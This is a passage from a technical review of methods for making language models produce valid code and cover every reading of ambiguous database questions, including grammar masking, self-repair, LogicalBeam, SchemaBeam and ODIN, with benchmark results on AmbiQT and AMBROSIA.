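1. A parser reads the unfinished program and lists the kinds of symbol that may follow, such as a name, a comma or an opening bracket. It also sets aside the last word if that word may still be incomplete.
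2. The software looks up which tokens in the model's vocabulary could continue that last word and begin one of the permitted sequences.
3. It sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest. Greedy decoding, sampling or beam search then chooses from what remains.
4. It permits the token that ends the text only when the program is grammatically complete.

The lookup is the difficult part because a model's tokens do not line up with the symbols of a programming language. After `def is`, for example, the single token `_prime():` contains the rest of the function's name, both brackets and the colon. Checking every token against every permitted sequence at each step would be slow, but most of the results depend only on the grammar and the vocabulary. Ugare and colleagues therefore compute a table of these results in advance, which takes less than ten minutes for each combination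 of model and grammar.

A small arithmetic language with only four functions illustrates the effect of masking. When asked for the area of an equilateral triangle, LLaMA-7B called a function `math_area`, which does not exist. Masking blocks the token `_area` after `math`, and the most probable permitted token is `_sqrt`, which leads to the square-root function. This works because the grammar lists the function names. A general SQL grammar does not list a particular database's columns, so it would allow `studnet_number` unless the software also restricted names to those in the schema.

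In tests on Python and Go with three models and two benchmarks, masking removed between 91% and 99% of the syntax errors. All the remaining errors that Ugare and colleagues examined came from programs that reached the length limit before they were complete. Masking guarantees that each unfinished program can still become grammatical, but not that the model will finish it within the limit.

In Go, removing syntax errors did little to improve correctness. For WizardCoder-1B on HumanEval, masking reduced the number of programs with syntax errors from 1,031 to 50, but pass@1 rose only from 9.3% to 9.5%. If the additional programs that parsed had been correct as often as those that parsed without masking, pass@1 would have been about 13%. Correctness improved more in SQL. On the Spider questions, masking raised the share of Llama-3.2-3B's queries that ran from 67.4% to 81.4%, and the share that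 were correct from 28.6% to 34.9%. About 45% of the newly working queries were correct, close to the proportion among queries that had worked before.

The most likely explanation is that most of the SQL errors were slips in queries that were otherwise as sound as the rest, whereas most of the Go errors were in programs that would have failed even with correct syntax.

Masking may add to the problem because it corrects a program's syntax but keeps its opening. Suppose a model opens half its programs with a loop and half with a library call, and that nine in ten of the loop programs go on to contain a syntax error while none of the others do. If the software discards broken programs and redraws, only about 9% of the survivors open with a loop. Masking forces every loop program to a grammatical end, so they still make up half the pool. When the syntax error is a symptom of a bad start, masking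 therefore keeps a start that redrawing would abandon. This can be an advantage for a neglected reading of the request that is harder to implement, because masking does not reduce that reading's share of the candidates, though it does not make those programs correct either.

Masking also requires access to the model's token probabilities at every step, so Ugare and colleagues could not apply it to GPT-4 or Gemini and tested only models whose weights are public.

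### Sending the error message back

In a third remedy, the software runs the faulty program, then gives the model the program and its error message and asks for a corrected version. For a missing bracket in a long program, this seems plainly better than starting again, since a new draft could introduce errors in parts that were correct. But each correction requires another call to the model, which could have been used to generate a new program, so it is worthwhile only if it is more likely to succeed than a fresh attempt.

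Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repairing faulty programs with drafting more programs independently, keeping the total number of programs equal. They used Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on 300 APPS problems. For repair, the model first drafted several programs, and the software ran them against the tests. If none passed, the model received each faulty program with its error message, explained what was wrong, and wrote a corrected version. They compared a repair run that produced 20 programs in total with pass@20 for 20 independent drafts. Both methods could use the full set of tests to identify correct programs.

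For GPT-4 on APPS, the result depended on how the budget was split between drafts and rewrites. Ten drafts with one rewrite each solved 5% more problems than 20 fresh drafts, while two drafts with ten rewrites each solved 3% fewer than 22 fresh drafts. Both percentages are relative to the score for fresh drafts. With the best split, GPT-4 gained about 8%. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing on APPS overall, though it gained up to 34% on the hardest problems. The pattern was the same when Olausson and colleagues measured the budget in tokens instead of programs, which matters because the explanations also cost money.

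Across all three models, adding drafts helped more reliably than adding rewrites. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger set of drafts is more likely to contain one that is close to correct, which a rewrite can then fix. They also found that success rates for drafting and rewriting tend to be correlated. On an easy task, a rewrite and a new draft both usually work.

The weak point in rewriting was the diagnosis of the error. For 40 faulty programs written by GPT-4, the researchers compared the model's own explanations of the errors with those of human programmers. Rewrites based on GPT-4's explanations passed the tests 33.3% of the time, compared with 52.6% for those based on human explanations. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously inaccurate, against 7 of the 80 human ones. Syntax errors are much easier to diagnose than failed tests, because the error message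 gives the location and often the cause. The experiment included both kinds of failure, so it may understate how well rewriting works on syntax errors alone. It also tested 2023 models on short, self-contained problems, and current models may well diagnose their own mistakes better.

In 2026, Chen and Ozsoy built error feedback into a system for Cypher, which runs each query and checks the result. If the database reports an error, the model receives the question, the query, the error message and a list of 32 common faults, and must name the fault and its cause before rewriting the query. If the query returns no rows, the system first tries two checks that take less computation than a rewrite. It reverses the direction of every link in the query and keeps the change if data appear. If that fails, it looks up the query's search terms in the database and passes the stored names to the model.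 For example, a query for films from "United States" finds nothing because the graph stores the country as "United States of America". The system allows at most three rewrites per question.

The feedback loop, together with worked examples and a set of rules for avoiding common faults, raised gpt-5.4-mini's accuracy from 63.4% to 88.5%. Removing only the loop lowered accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. Only 6.5% of the model's unaided queries had failed to run, so much of the loop's benefit probably came from responding to empty results rather than error messages. Chen and Ozsoy point out that the loop adds at most three calls, but this limit does not show whether three fresh drafts would have done as well.

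With the full system, 99.8% of the queries ran. It still answered 270 questions wrongly, and only about four of those failures were queries that did not run. When a query returns plausible rows, the database reports no error, so the loop stops at the first draft, even if the query is wrong or follows the wrong reading of an ambiguous request. The failed tests in the experiment by Olausson and colleagues were more informative because they included the expected output, which can reveal the intended reading as well as the mistake. A person who asks a database a question seldom has the expected output.

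## Decoding methods tested on questions with two correct queries

To check whether a candidate pool contains every reading of a question, researchers need questions whose correct queries they already know. Bhaskar and colleagues made 3,046 of these for AmbiQT by altering Spider. They left the questions alone and edited the schemas, which gave them more control, so that each question had two correct queries. The edits produce four types of ambiguity:

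| Type | Questions | Edit to the schema | Example of the two queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column | 1,240 | Two synonyms replace a column's name | Read a singer's country from `nationality` or from `citizenship` |
| Table | 1,417 | Two tables with synonymous names replace one | Count the singers in `artist` or in `performer` |
| Join | 288 | A second table repeats one column | Read a shop's district from `shop`, or join `shop_district` to get it |
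| Precomputed aggregate | 101 | A new table stores sums, averages, minimums and maximums | Compute the average capacity from `stadium`, or read it from `stadium_capacity` |

ChatGPT supplied the synonyms. Bhaskar and colleagues removed the original column name because Spider's questions often repeat column names word for word, which would have made that column the better match. They edited one column at a time and produced up to three new questions from each original.

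The methods were scored on EitherInTopK and BothInTopK. EitherInTopK is the share of questions for which at least one of the two reference queries appears among the first k candidates. BothInTopK is the share for which both appear, so it measures interpretation coverage on questions with two readings. In the main results, k is five. The gap between the two scores is the share of questions for which the model wrote only one of the two correct queries.

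### Sampling and beam search in 2023

Most of the decoding comparisons in the 2023 paper used T5-3B, which is now outdated. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Decoding method | Column, either | Column, both | Table, both | Join, both | Aggregate, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 59.0 | 11.7 | 21.9 | 27.8 | 15.8 |
| Sampling from the 50 most probable tokens | 52.0 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
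| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.9 | 51.7 | 2.5 | 7.1 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

Beam search found at least one correct query for most column questions but rarely found both, and sampling did worse. Nucleus sampling was at a disadvantage because a threshold of 0.9 can remove the second column name, as in the student example. Sampling from the 50 most probable tokens is a better test because those tokens would normally include the start of both names. It still found both queries for only 3.3% of the column questions. Of its pools with at least one correct query, 6.3% had both. If every question were equally skewed, a 1.3% chance per attempt of following the less likely reading would produce that figure. Such a small chance fits the token probabilities above 0.99 that Bhaskar and colleagues saw in T5-3B's output.

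Other models besides T5-3B also have such skewed probabilities. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Alignment tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow instructions and human preferences, typically divides this number by two to five. At the start of an answer, it can fall from 12 to 1.2. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities again, but *ODIN* (Vaidya, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the added variety in SQL doesn't change the query's result. The model renames tables within the query, swaps one date function for another or adds a subquery.

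Beam search has a different weakness, which the full output for the earlier question about high-school students shows well. The user also wants each student's number of friends, and the correct queries read the name from `full_name` or `given_name`. T5-3B's five best queries were:

| Rank | Column used for the name | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `given_name` | Nothing; this query is correct |
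| 2 | `given_name` | Groups the rows by `highschooler`, which is a table |
| 3 | `given_name` | Links the tables through the wrong column and groups by school grade |
| 4 | `name` | Nothing, but the column does not exist |
| 5 | `giving_name` | Nothing, but the column does not exist |

Four of the five returned queries were faulty versions of the first query, and `full_name` never appeared. A wider beam usually reduced coverage because the search found more variants of the favored query, which then outranked queries for the other reading and kept them out of the top five. Returning three times as many queries helped only slightly, except on table questions.

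Newer models have reduced the problem but not removed it. Beam search with Qwen3.6-27B covered both readings on 32.4% of column questions. *Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that covered both readings on 43.9% of a filtered version of AmbiQT.

### LogicalBeam

Bhaskar and colleagues designed their own decoding method, LogicalBeam, around the mistakes that T5-3B made on ordinary Spider questions. Missing or extra joins spoiled 8.9% of its first answers, missing or extra columns 4.5%, and wrong table or column names 2.5%. LogicalBeam therefore varies these features deliberately and leaves the rest of the query alone. It uses two models, both trained on Spider, in five steps:

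1. **Predict a plan and a template.** The first model writes down how many joins the query needs and how many columns it should return. It then writes a template, which is a query with placeholders for names and values, such as `SELECT column FROM table WHERE column > number`.
2. **Change the counts.** If the plan has j joins and s returned columns, the software adds four more plans: one join fewer, one join more, one column fewer and one column more. It skips plans with a negative number of joins, more than three joins or no columns.
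3. **Write a template for each plan.** The model receives each plan as the fixed opening of its output and completes it by greedy decoding. This gives at most five templates.
4. **Fill in the names.** The second model fills each template by beam search. Where the template calls for a table or column, the search can branch, but only to tokens that begin a name in the schema. Everywhere else it must take the most probable token.
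5. **Collect the results.** The software takes the two best queries from each template and the two best from ordinary beam search, removes duplicates and returns the first five.

The researchers had to force the plans to differ because the skew affected the templates too. When they sampled the counts from the model's predictions, the probabilities were again extremely lopsided. Beam search over templates mostly produced trivial changes, such as specifying ascending order when that is already the default.

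Changing the plan let LogicalBeam find a correct query that ordinary beam search missed for a question about shops. The user wants each shop's name, location and district, and the edited schema stores the district in both `shop` and `shop_district`. None of the five queries from ordinary beam search contained a join, and one misspelled `FROM` as `form`. LogicalBeam's fifth query joined the two tables, so its pool contained both correct queries. Its second query still selected `location and district`, which SQL treats as a logical operation on two values, so LogicalBeam does not remove small errors from the pool.

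Bhaskar and colleagues also measured what the separate parts contribute. The table gives BothInTopK in per cent:

| Version | Column | Table | Join | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B with ordinary beam search | 11.7 | 21.9 | 27.8 | 15.8 |
| One template model and one filling model, ordinary search | 16.0 | 28.4 | 54.5 | 27.7 |
| The same with changed counts | 16.1 | 28.2 | 62.2 | 30.7 |
| The same with branching only at names (full LogicalBeam) | 28.0 | 42.6 | 59.4 | 24.8 |

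Changing the counts helped where the two readings differ in structure but had almost no effect on column and table questions, where both readings have the same structure. Branching at names raised coverage of column and table questions by 12 to 14 percentage points. It slightly lowered coverage of the other two types, probably because the additional names displaced queries with a different structure. The drop for aggregates was only six questions.

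The full method covered both readings on 28.0% of column questions, compared with 22.7% when ChatGPT listed five queries in one reply. It also raised the share of ordinary Spider questions with a correct query among the first five from 78.2% to 81.3%.

Later tests reproduced the column result closely. Vaidya and colleagues obtained 29.1% with a version they trained themselves, and Jiang and colleagues obtained 27.4% with the released models. The join result is much less certain, because Vaidya's group measured 31.6% and Jiang's group measured 63.2%, compared with the original 59.4%.

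### How SchemaBeam finds the neighboring names

In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues introduced SchemaBeam, which needs no extra training. It runs an ordinary beam search but changes the model's scores whenever the model is about to write a table or column name. The method rests on an observation about schemas: names that make a question ambiguous tend to have related meanings. In a sample of 80 ambiguous questions, the embeddings of such names were on average more similar than those of randomly chosen pairs. (An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with related meanings have similar lists.)

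The software first has to detect when the model is writing a name. Before any questions arrive, it splits each name in the schema into tokens and stores them in a prefix tree, where names that start with the same tokens share a path. After `book`, for example, one branch continues with `.name`, and another with `.IS` and then `BN`, which completes `book.ISBN`. During generation, a pointer tracks the position in the tree. While the model writes keywords or values, the pointer is inactive and the software doesn't change the scores. When the most probable next token could begin a name, the pointer moves to the root of the tree and follows the model's tokens downwards.

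At each position in the tree, only the tokens on the next branches can continue a real name, so SchemaBeam blocks all others by setting their scores to minus infinity. If the `book` table has no `title` column, the model cannot write `book.title`. The model can still write an invented table name if the name's first token does not begin any name in the schema, because the pointer then stays inactive.

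The software also leaves column names alone in the `ON` part of a join, where the links between tables determine which columns belong and a different column would break the join. It ignores columns inside `COUNT` to avoid adding pointless variation.

Next, the software computes an embedding for every name and measures the similarity of every pair, once per database. The raw similarities depend heavily on the embedding model, so the software replaces each one with the fraction of pairs that have a lower similarity. The result, S(i, j), ranges from 0 to 1.

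A single token can lead to several names, however. The token `author` may be the start of `author.name`, `author.country` or `author.id`. Suppose that q is the permitted token with the highest score and d is another permitted token. For each name that d can lead to, the software finds the most similar name that q can lead to. It then averages these best matches:

sim(q, d) = average over names j reachable through d of [ maximum over names i reachable through q of S(i, j) ]

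Averaging over all pairs instead would make a table with many columns look unlike every other table, because most of its columns have no counterpart elsewhere. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, that simpler average reduced coverage of table questions from 39.0% to 33.9% but made almost no difference to column questions.

### The boost, and one step worked through

The scores that a model computes before the softmax turns them into probabilities are called logits. Let z_q be the highest logit among the permitted tokens and z_r the second highest. SchemaBeam leaves z_q unchanged and raises the logit of every other permitted token d:

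new z_d = z_d + α × (z_q − z_r) × sim(q, d)

The strength α is between 0 and 1. Jiang and colleagues used 0.7 for one model and 0.8 for the other two. The boost is proportional to the gap between the two highest logits, so it is largest when the model gives one name a much higher probability than any other.

The boost cannot change which permitted token has the highest logit. Every other permitted token starts at or below z_r, and the boost is at most α(z_q − z_r) because the similarity is at most 1. The new logit of d is therefore at most z_r + α(z_q − z_r), which is below z_q whenever α < 1 and z_q > z_r. With α = 0.8, at least a fifth of the gap between z_q and z_r remains.

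Suppose the model is answering the earlier request for the ids of all students and has written `SELECT students.`, and that each possible next name is a single token. The logits and similarities below are invented, and α is 0.8.

| Next name | Logit | Similarity to `student_number` | Boost | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `student_number` | 10.0 | – | – | 10.00 |
| `id` (not in the schema) | 5.0 | – | blocked | −∞ |
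| `name` | 4.5 | 0.40 | 1.76 | 6.26 |
| `admission_number` | 4.0 | 0.95 | 4.18 | 8.18 |

The highest permitted logit is 10.0 and the runner-up is `name` with 4.5, so the gap is 5.5 and the largest possible boost is 0.8 × 5.5 = 4.4. The admission number receives 95% of that. The softmax turns these logits into the following probabilities:

| Next name | Original | After blocking only | After blocking and boosting |
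|---|---|---|---|
| `student_number` | 98.7% | 99.3% | 84.3% |
| `id` | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| `name` | 0.4% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| `admission_number` | 0.2% | 0.2% | 13.7% |

Blocking removes the invented column but leaves the second reading as improbable as before. The boost makes that reading more than 50 times as likely and moves it ahead of `name`. In a beam search, a reworded student-number query with a probability of 1% would have ranked above the admission-number query before the boost, but would rank below it afterward.

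To reduce near-copies, SchemaBeam also blocks tokens that only affect formatting, such as trailing semicolons. It then compares the grammatical structure of the finished queries and removes duplicates.

The guarantee about the first choice applies to one token at a time. In the example, `student_number` stays first but its probability drops from 98.7% to 84.3%, and a query with several names can lose probability at each of them. Beam search compares whole queries, so a correct query may rank lower even though every name in it was the model's first choice. Jiang and colleagues show a question requiring `COUNT(*)` for which ordinary beam search succeeded and SchemaBeam failed. SchemaBeam identified the ambiguous columns but also varied other names, and it ranked the correct queries too low.

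### Results with three models

Jiang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Qwen3.6-27B on all the AmbiQT types except precomputed aggregates. They sampled at temperature 1.0, used a beam width of ten, and scored the first five queries. "Blocking only" is beam search that rejects names outside the schema but has no similarity boost. The table gives BothInTopK in per cent.

| Model | Type | Sampling | Beam search | Blocking only | SchemaBeam |
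|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Column | 11.8 | 10.6 | 17.9 | 38.4 |
| | Table | 17.2 | 17.2 | 24.8 | 39.0 |
| | Join | 23.5 | 16.6 | 31.4 | 54.8 |
| Qwen Coder 14B | Column | 14.4 | 16.4 | 21.2 | 44.5 |
| | Table | 23.8 | 23.8 | 30.2 | 54.5 |
| | Join | 23.3 | 40.3 | 41.7 | 76.6 |
| Qwen 27B | Column | 20.7 | 32.4 | 35.0 | 47.4 |
| | Table | 22.4 | 29.5 | 33.2 | 53.1 |
| | Join | 21.6 | 58.6 | 61.0 | 81.7 |

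SchemaBeam had the best coverage in all nine comparisons. It took only about 10% longer than ordinary beam search, whereas LogicalBeam took about four times as long.

Some of the improvement has nothing to do with ambiguity. If a beam wastes places on columns that do not exist, removing them makes room for correct queries of any kind. The results for blocking alone make it possible to estimate this share. On column questions, blocking accounts for 26% of SchemaBeam's gain over beam search with Llama, and for 17% with each Qwen model. For Llama, a second experiment that removed components one after another allows a finer breakdown, in percentage points:

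| Step | Column questions | Table questions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking names outside the schema | +7.3 | +7.6 |
| Boosting similar names | +17.9 | +9.8 |
| Blocking formatting tokens | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| Removing duplicate queries | +2.2 | +3.4 |
| Total gain over beam search | +27.8 | +21.9 |

The similarity boost accounts for about two-thirds of the gain on column questions and a little under half on table questions. These shares depend on the order of the steps, since removing duplicates helps more once the beam contains other candidates to replace them. Blocking both prevents invented names and narrows the search.

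With Qwen 27B, SchemaBeam raised EitherInTopK, the share of column questions with at least one correct query among the candidates, only from 70.6% to 71.2%. The share with both correct queries rose by 15 points, so nearly all of this model's improvement came from adding the second reading to pools that already contained the first. With the two smaller models, EitherInTopK rose by more than five points, so SchemaBeam also found correct queries for some questions that previously had none. Some of these were questions where the model's preferred name was wrong but similar to a correct one.

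Among column questions with at least one correct query, ordinary beam search found both correct queries in 18% of cases with Llama, 26% with Qwen Coder and 46% with Qwen 27B. SchemaBeam raised these figures to 61%, 65% and 67%, removing most of the difference between the models in how often they missed the second reading. The remaining difference is mainly in their ability to write any correct query at all. Even with SchemaBeam, between 29% and 38% of the column questions had no correct query among the first five. According to Jiang and colleagues, the stronger models' remaining errors are usually in the structure of the query, such as a missing clause or an unnecessary subquery, which different column names cannot fix.

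With Qwen 27B, the extra variety lowered the share of table questions with at least one correct query from 77.6% to 75.4%. For Llama, coverage rose steadily as α increased to about 0.8 and then declined, because a larger boost overrides the model's estimate of which names suit the question. Jiang and colleagues measured that curve on AmbiQT itself, so the reported scores may benefit slightly from tuning to the benchmark.

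### The limits of edited schemas

Editing a schema ensures that a question has two correct queries, so researchers do not have to argue about whether it is ambiguous. Because both new names replace the original, neither has an obvious advantage. This makes AmbiQT a good test of whether a decoding method can produce a correct query that the model would otherwise tend to omit. It does not measure how often users ask ambiguous questions or which reading they prefer.

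The edits also suit SchemaBeam unusually well, because most of AmbiQT's ambiguity comes from pairs of synonyms, which a method that boosts names with similar meanings should find easily. For *AMBROSIA*, a harder test, Saparina and Lapata (2024) generated new databases and had people write the questions. One group of these questions is vague about which item in the database it refers to. A "banking institution" could be a bank or one of its branches. On 373 such questions, SchemaBeam raised coverage from 8.9% to 23.6% with Llama, from 6.3% to 19.2% with Qwen Coder and from 13.8% to 25.8% with Qwen 27B. The boost therefore works beyond synonyms, but it still misses at least one reading on 74% to 81% of the questions, depending on the model.

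Training on edited schemas can also teach a model to handle one benchmark's ambiguous questions without teaching it to handle ambiguity in general. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Disambiguate First Parse Later*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write several queries for questions in the style of AmbiQT. The trained model covered every reading on 63.2% of AmbiQT's questions but on only 0.4% of AMBROSIA's.

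A more basic objection, raised by Saparina and Lapata, is that AmbiQT often duplicates information. A database with identical `Screenwriters` and `Scriptwriters` tables would permit vague questions, but nobody would design it that way. In *AskWise*, Liang, Mei and Fan (2026) examined the effect of this duplication on the 1,240 column questions by rebuilding the missing columns from the published list of synonyms and running both reference queries. Twenty questions failed to run, and 14 more had too few distinct values for the next step. On all the remaining 1,206, the two queries returned the same answer.

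Liang and colleagues then swapped two values in one of the duplicate columns and ran the queries again. The answers now differed for 424 questions, or 35%. For the others they still matched, sometimes because swapping two values in a column does not change its average. On the unaltered data, a user would not have noticed which query the system chose, and a system that merges candidates with identical results would discard one of the two readings that AmbiQT requires.

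This does not invalidate the coverage scores. If Bhaskar and colleagues had compared only the answers from the duplicated columns, any pool with one correct column query would have counted as containing both, and the two scores would have been equal. Their published scoring scripts can run on Spider's original databases, which contain neither synonym, so the scripts probably translate the names before running a query. The scores are best understood as measuring whether a model writes queries using both names.

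Comparing results can also be too lenient when a correct query returns no rows, because a wrong query may also return none. For their 2025 experiments, Saparina and Lapata removed AmbiQT questions with empty results and kept about 1,800 of 3,000. The original AmbiQT paper also reports scores based on comparing the queries' parts, which does not depend on the data. By that measure, beam search with T5-3B covered 12.2% of the column questions and LogicalBeam covered 27.7%, almost the same as the earlier figures.

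*PRACTIQ* (2024) has an example of a better edit. For a question about the capacity of stadiums, it replaces the capacity column with "Standing Capacity" and "Seating Capacity". These names are similar but mean different things, so choosing between them can change the answer.

Even with realistic data, a benchmark of ambiguous names would cover only some of the ambiguity in real questions. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes 44 questions in a standard benchmark that were ambiguous without anyone having edited them to be. Only nine concerned the choice of a table, column or stored value. For example, "Fresno schools" could mean schools in the city or in the county, and a driver's points could come from single races or from the season's running total. Another 20 left open exactly what to return or how to match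 a value. For example, a request for posts tagged "humor" may or may not include posts that also have other tags. Both readings use the same column and differ only in how they match its contents to the word, so a search that branches at names would not separate them.

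## Prompting the model to write out several readings

A prompt can ask for several readings however they differ, even if they use the same names. Prompting also works with commercial models whose token probabilities outsiders cannot adjust. However, the model may still leave out the readings it normally omits.

### Asking for five queries at once

In 2023, Bhaskar and colleagues used AmbiQT to compare ChatGPT's lists of five queries with repeated calls to Codex. The table gives the percentage of questions for which both correct queries appeared.

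| Type of ambiguity | ChatGPT, one list | Codex, repeated calls |
|---|---|---|
| Column | 22.7 | 10.4 |
| Table | 37.3 | 14.3 |
| Join | 15.6 | 43.8 |
| Precomputed aggregate | 8.9 | 24.7 |

The list did better when the two readings differed only in a name and worse when they differed in structure. Codex wrote at least one correct query more often than ChatGPT for all four types, so ChatGPT's lead on columns and tables came from adding the second reading, not from writing better SQL.

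Those were two different models, which could explain the contrast. In 2026, Jiang and colleagues compared the methods on a single model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, and found much the same pattern. Their prompt warned that the question might be ambiguous and asked for a query for each reading. It covered both readings on 23.8% of column questions and 58.4% of table questions, compared with 16.4% and 23.8% for beam search. On join questions it did worse, covering both readings on 33.5%, compared with 40.3% for beam search. The prompt also more often produced no correct query. On join questions, it produced at least one correct query 74.9% of the time, compared with 87.9% for beam search.

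Much of the benefit of asking for a list of answers may come from having the model reason about possible meanings first. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* tested a small model, Qwen3 4B, on 123 ambiguous questions about short passages of text. Ten separate samples covered every accepted answer for 18.7% of the questions, and one list of up to five answers did so for 35.8%. Without the instruction to reason about possible meanings first, the list did so for only 14.6%. The comparison puts sampling at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the top-p threshold of 0.8 used for the samples can remove the second reading altogether.

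### Ambiguity in the wording

Saparina and Lapata designed AMBROSIA so that its questions would be ambiguous even without AmbiQT's duplicated names. The benchmark has 1,277 ambiguous questions, of three kinds:

- **Scope** (501 questions). "What activities does each gym offer?" may ask for a separate list for each gym, or for the activities that all the gyms have in common.
- **Attachment** (362 questions). In "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers.
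- **Vagueness** (414 questions). "Who issued CD Special?" may ask for a bank, a branch or both.

The generated databases had to make the readings distinguishable. For the gym question, several gyms had to share at least one class, or the second reading would have returned nothing. Annotators also wrote a clear version of each reading.

Attachment questions show how closely a reading can resemble a slip. In simplified form, the two correct conditions for the film question are:

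```sql
WHERE (genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller') AND budget = 20
WHERE genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller' AND budget = 20
```

SQL evaluates `AND` before `OR`, so without the brackets the budget condition applies only to thrillers. The second line is correct if the user meant that, but it is missing brackets if the user meant the budget to apply to both genres. Both lines run, and only the user can say which one is wrong.

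In 2024, Saparina and Lapata asked six models to write a query for each reading of a question, without giving them examples. The best model, Llama 3 70B, covered every reading for 1.9% of the ambiguous questions, and GPT-4o did so for 0.4%. Taking the five best queries from a beam search did no better. When Llama wrote a correct query for an attachment question, it applied the condition to both items 98% of the time.

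Llama wrote the right query for 90.4% of the clear versions of scope questions. Each scope question has two clear versions, so Llama must have solved both for at least 81% of the questions. When it saw only the ambiguous wording, it covered both readings for 2.9%, so writing the SQL was not the main difficulty. For attachment questions, Llama solved only 24% of the clear versions, so many of its failures would remain even if it listed every reading.

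Newer models do better, but by less than their general progress might suggest. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* reports that the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 covered all readings for 8.4% of 131 held-out AMBROSIA questions at its low reasoning setting and 16.0% at its high one. At the high setting, it found the right query for 82.2% of the clear questions.

### Readings first, SQL second

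A model that writes several queries at once has to find the readings and express them in SQL at the same time. In their 2025 work, Saparina and Lapata split the job. Their example is "return the rating of each hotel", where the rating could be the number of stars, the guests' review score or both. The method has four steps:

1. **List the readings.** Llama 3.1 8B writes every meaning it can find in plain English, such as "How many stars were assigned to each hotel?"
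2. **Fill the gaps.** A second copy of Llama, with extra training, receives the question, the database and the list. It adds missing readings or states that the list is complete.
3. **Translate.** Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger model for code, turns each reading into a query.
4. **Remove duplicates.** The software runs the queries and can drop any that return the same result as another.

The second step needs training examples of incomplete lists, but it is hard to judge automatically whether two English sentences mean the same thing, so Saparina and Lapata compared query results instead. They took about 5,000 questions with two correct queries each, made in the same way as AmbiQT's, and had Llama rewrite each question once for each synonym. They then ran the first step on the original question, translated the resulting readings into queries and ran those. If none of them returned the same result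 as one of the correct queries, the list was missing that query's reading, and the rewritten question for that reading became the text the second model was trained to produce.

The table shows how often each method covered every reading, in per cent.

| Method | AmbiQT | AMBROSIA |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Llama directly for several queries | 12.3 | 0.9 |
| Ask for readings, then translate | 26.0 | 16.9 |
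| The same, after Llama reviews its own list | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| The same as the second row, with trained gap-filling | 53.2 | 18.8 |
| Translate readings written by people | – | 49.0 |

The second row differs from the first in two ways, one of which is that the larger Qwen model wrote the SQL instead of Llama. Model size does not fully explain the results, because the complete method still covered 40.2% of AmbiQT and 10.9% of AMBROSIA with a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen as the translator.

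Asking Llama to check its own list worsened the results because it threw out valid readings. Using a second model trained to fill gaps in the list doubled coverage on AmbiQT but added only two points on AMBROSIA. The second model had learned from pairs of synonyms, and AMBROSIA has few of those. When Saparina and Lapata trained it on AMBROSIA instead, the pattern reversed, with coverage rising to 30.5% on held-out AMBROSIA questions but only to 30.0% on AmbiQT. The model seems to learn mainly the kinds of gap it sees in training.

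In the last row, the translator had a perfect list of readings, written by people, but produced a full set of correct queries for only 49.0% of the questions. So about 51 of every 100 AMBROSIA questions fail in translation alone, and roughly another 30 fail because the list of readings is incomplete or inaccurate. Some of the translation failures come from conventions, such as which columns the benchmark expects in the answer. A Llama 8B model trained on AMBROSIA's own queries covered 66.4% of the held-out questions without writing out any readings, more than the 32-billion-parameter translator covered with readings written by people.

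### Hiding names that earlier queries used

Another way to get a different query is to put all earlier queries in the prompt and ask the model for one with a different result. Vaidya and colleagues found that this produced more real variety than a high temperature did, but the model began to repeat itself once the prompt held many queries.

Their own system, ODIN, removes the option to repeat. After the model writes a query, ODIN deletes one of the columns it used from the schema in the prompt and asks again. If the first query read a student's hometown from `birthplace`, the model no longer sees that column and may turn to `origin`. The number of possible deletions grows very fast, so ODIN scores each reduced schema and tries the most promising one first:

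score = minimum over phrases in the question of [ maximum over remaining columns of similarity(phrase, column) ]

Suppose that a user asks for the hometown and roll number of students, with these invented similarities:

| Phrase | `birthplace` | `origin` | `roll_num` |
|---|---|---|---|
| hometown | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| roll number | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Without `birthplace`, the best matches are 0.7 and 0.9, so the score is the minimum, 0.7. Without `roll_num`, they are 0.8 and 0.2, so the score is 0.2. ODIN therefore hides `birthplace` first. The minimum matters because a query is useless if even one phrase has no suitable column left.

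Hiding columns also produces wrong queries when no good substitute exists, so ODIN filters the results. It asks a language model whether each query answers the question, and the probability of "no" is the query's error score. ODIN sets the cut-off using past questions with known answers. With 99 such questions and a 5% limit on how often the filter may discard the correct query, the cut-off is the 95th-lowest error score among their correct queries. If the next question is of the same kind, its correct query is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it survives the filter at least 95% of the time. This technique, called conformal prediction, gives no guarantee if the correct query was never in the pool.

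Vaidya and colleagues tested ODIN with Claude 3 Haiku on a modified version of AmbiQT, in which each question has two to eight plausible queries but only one counts as correct. With ten queries per question, ODIN generated the correct one more often than the two simpler methods did (sampling at a high temperature and asking for a different result). Its lead was 27 percentage points on join questions, 10 on table questions and 8 on column questions. The filter then cut the list from ten queries to between four and five on average, which lowered the share of lists containing the correct query by 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points.

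ODIN can also record which query a user picks and add a hint to later prompts, for example that "hometown" means `origin`. With a single query per question, these hints raised accuracy by 30 points on join and column questions and by 8 on table questions. The benchmark favors such hints because the same phrase refers to the same column throughout a database. However, hiding columns cannot help with the film question, because both readings use the same columns.

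### Training a model to list readings

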